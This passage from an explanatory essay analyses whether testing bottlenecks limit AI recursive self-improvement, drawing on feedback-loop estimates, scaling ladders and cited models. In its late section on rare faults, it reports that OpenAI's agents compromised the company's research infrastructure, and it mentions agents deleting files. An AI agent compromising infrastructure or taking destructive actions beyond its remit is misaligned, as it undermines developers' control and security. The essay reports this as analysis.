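A developer with enough chips can test many candidates in parallel, which saves time but not compute. But this can't shorten a series of tests in which each step depends on the one before. If the steps of a scaling ladder take a day, a week and a month, every accepted change takes at least 38 days to test.

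A new candidate could still begin testing every day, so the delay need not reduce the number of improvements per year. The delay matters more for self-improvement, because a new version cannot help find the next improvements until its own tests are finished.

Researchers working in parallel may also duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research, allows for this by assuming that progress is proportional to effort raised to a power. If the power were 0.7, ten times the effort would bring only five times the progress.

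A developer who keeps the old version of a system can undo an upgrade, and so needs less certainty before adopting it. Gao and colleagues' small-scale experiments support this, since accepting any change that scored higher brought nearly as large a final gain as their careful method. But a developer will revert a change only if somebody notices the fault, and reverting cannot restore files an agent has already deleted. Later changes may also depend on the faulty one.

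Choosing better candidates saves many small tests but may save few large ones. In the three-step ladder from the previous section, raising the share of helpful candidates from 10% to 20% reduces the testing needed per accepted improvement only from about 1,390 units to 1,340, because each surviving candidate still needs its own large test.

If the developer combines the surviving changes in one large test and the combination passes, the testing needed per improvement falls from about 230 units to 130. Better judgment therefore helps far more when the developer can safely test changes together.

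A developer testing ideas for its own use has no reason to exaggerate, so it should make fewer false claims of success, but that doesn't make its ideas more likely to work. Most product changes at software companies also fail.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even a large one-time speedup would not necessarily lead to continuing acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleagues, models a loop in which better AI speeds up research and research makes training more efficient, which in turn produces better AI. The paper calls the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in staff or compute from outside the loop.

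Capability here is measured in points on Epoch AI's index. Research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that a 1% rise in effort eventually makes training about 1% more efficient. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. One extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15% to lead to another point, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1.

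Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Each point would then lead to about 0.6 of another, and the effect would fade. They stress that all these values are very uncertain and that the 9% appears to be rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, but that those from newer systems were probably approaching it.

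Testing could make the loop weaker than this calculation implies. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and an engineer who works faster may still have to wait for experiments. The historical data also come from years when staff and compute grew together. If only AI labor grew, the same increase in total effort might be much harder to achieve.

### Assumptions that divide the two sides

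How much testing slows a self-improving system depends first on how much larger the tests must get as models improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for all training, a developer that keeps its largest model the same can run twice as many tests on the same chips. But if the developer uses the saved compute to train a more capable model, and its tests must grow to match, it can't run any more tests than before.

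Small experiments could weaken this limit. If a developer can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of its largest one, it can run a thousand tests with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs does not change whether compute limits progress. An AI system that kept getting better at extrapolating could keep increasing the number of useful tests it ran with the same compute. For the slowdown to be small, either this must happen or most improvements must be testable without large runs.

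Testing would slow the system more if it had to rule out rare, dangerous faults, because that takes far more trials than confirming a higher average score. Some faults may appear only after the system has started using the new version. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards.

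The two sides also make different assumptions about which improvements remain. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful for changes that are cheap to verify, and warn that this could produce a temporary spurt of growth. Suppose such changes can affect only half the cost of producing a model. Even if agents eliminated that half, the total cost would fall by only a factor of two, and further savings would have to come from changes that need large runs to test.
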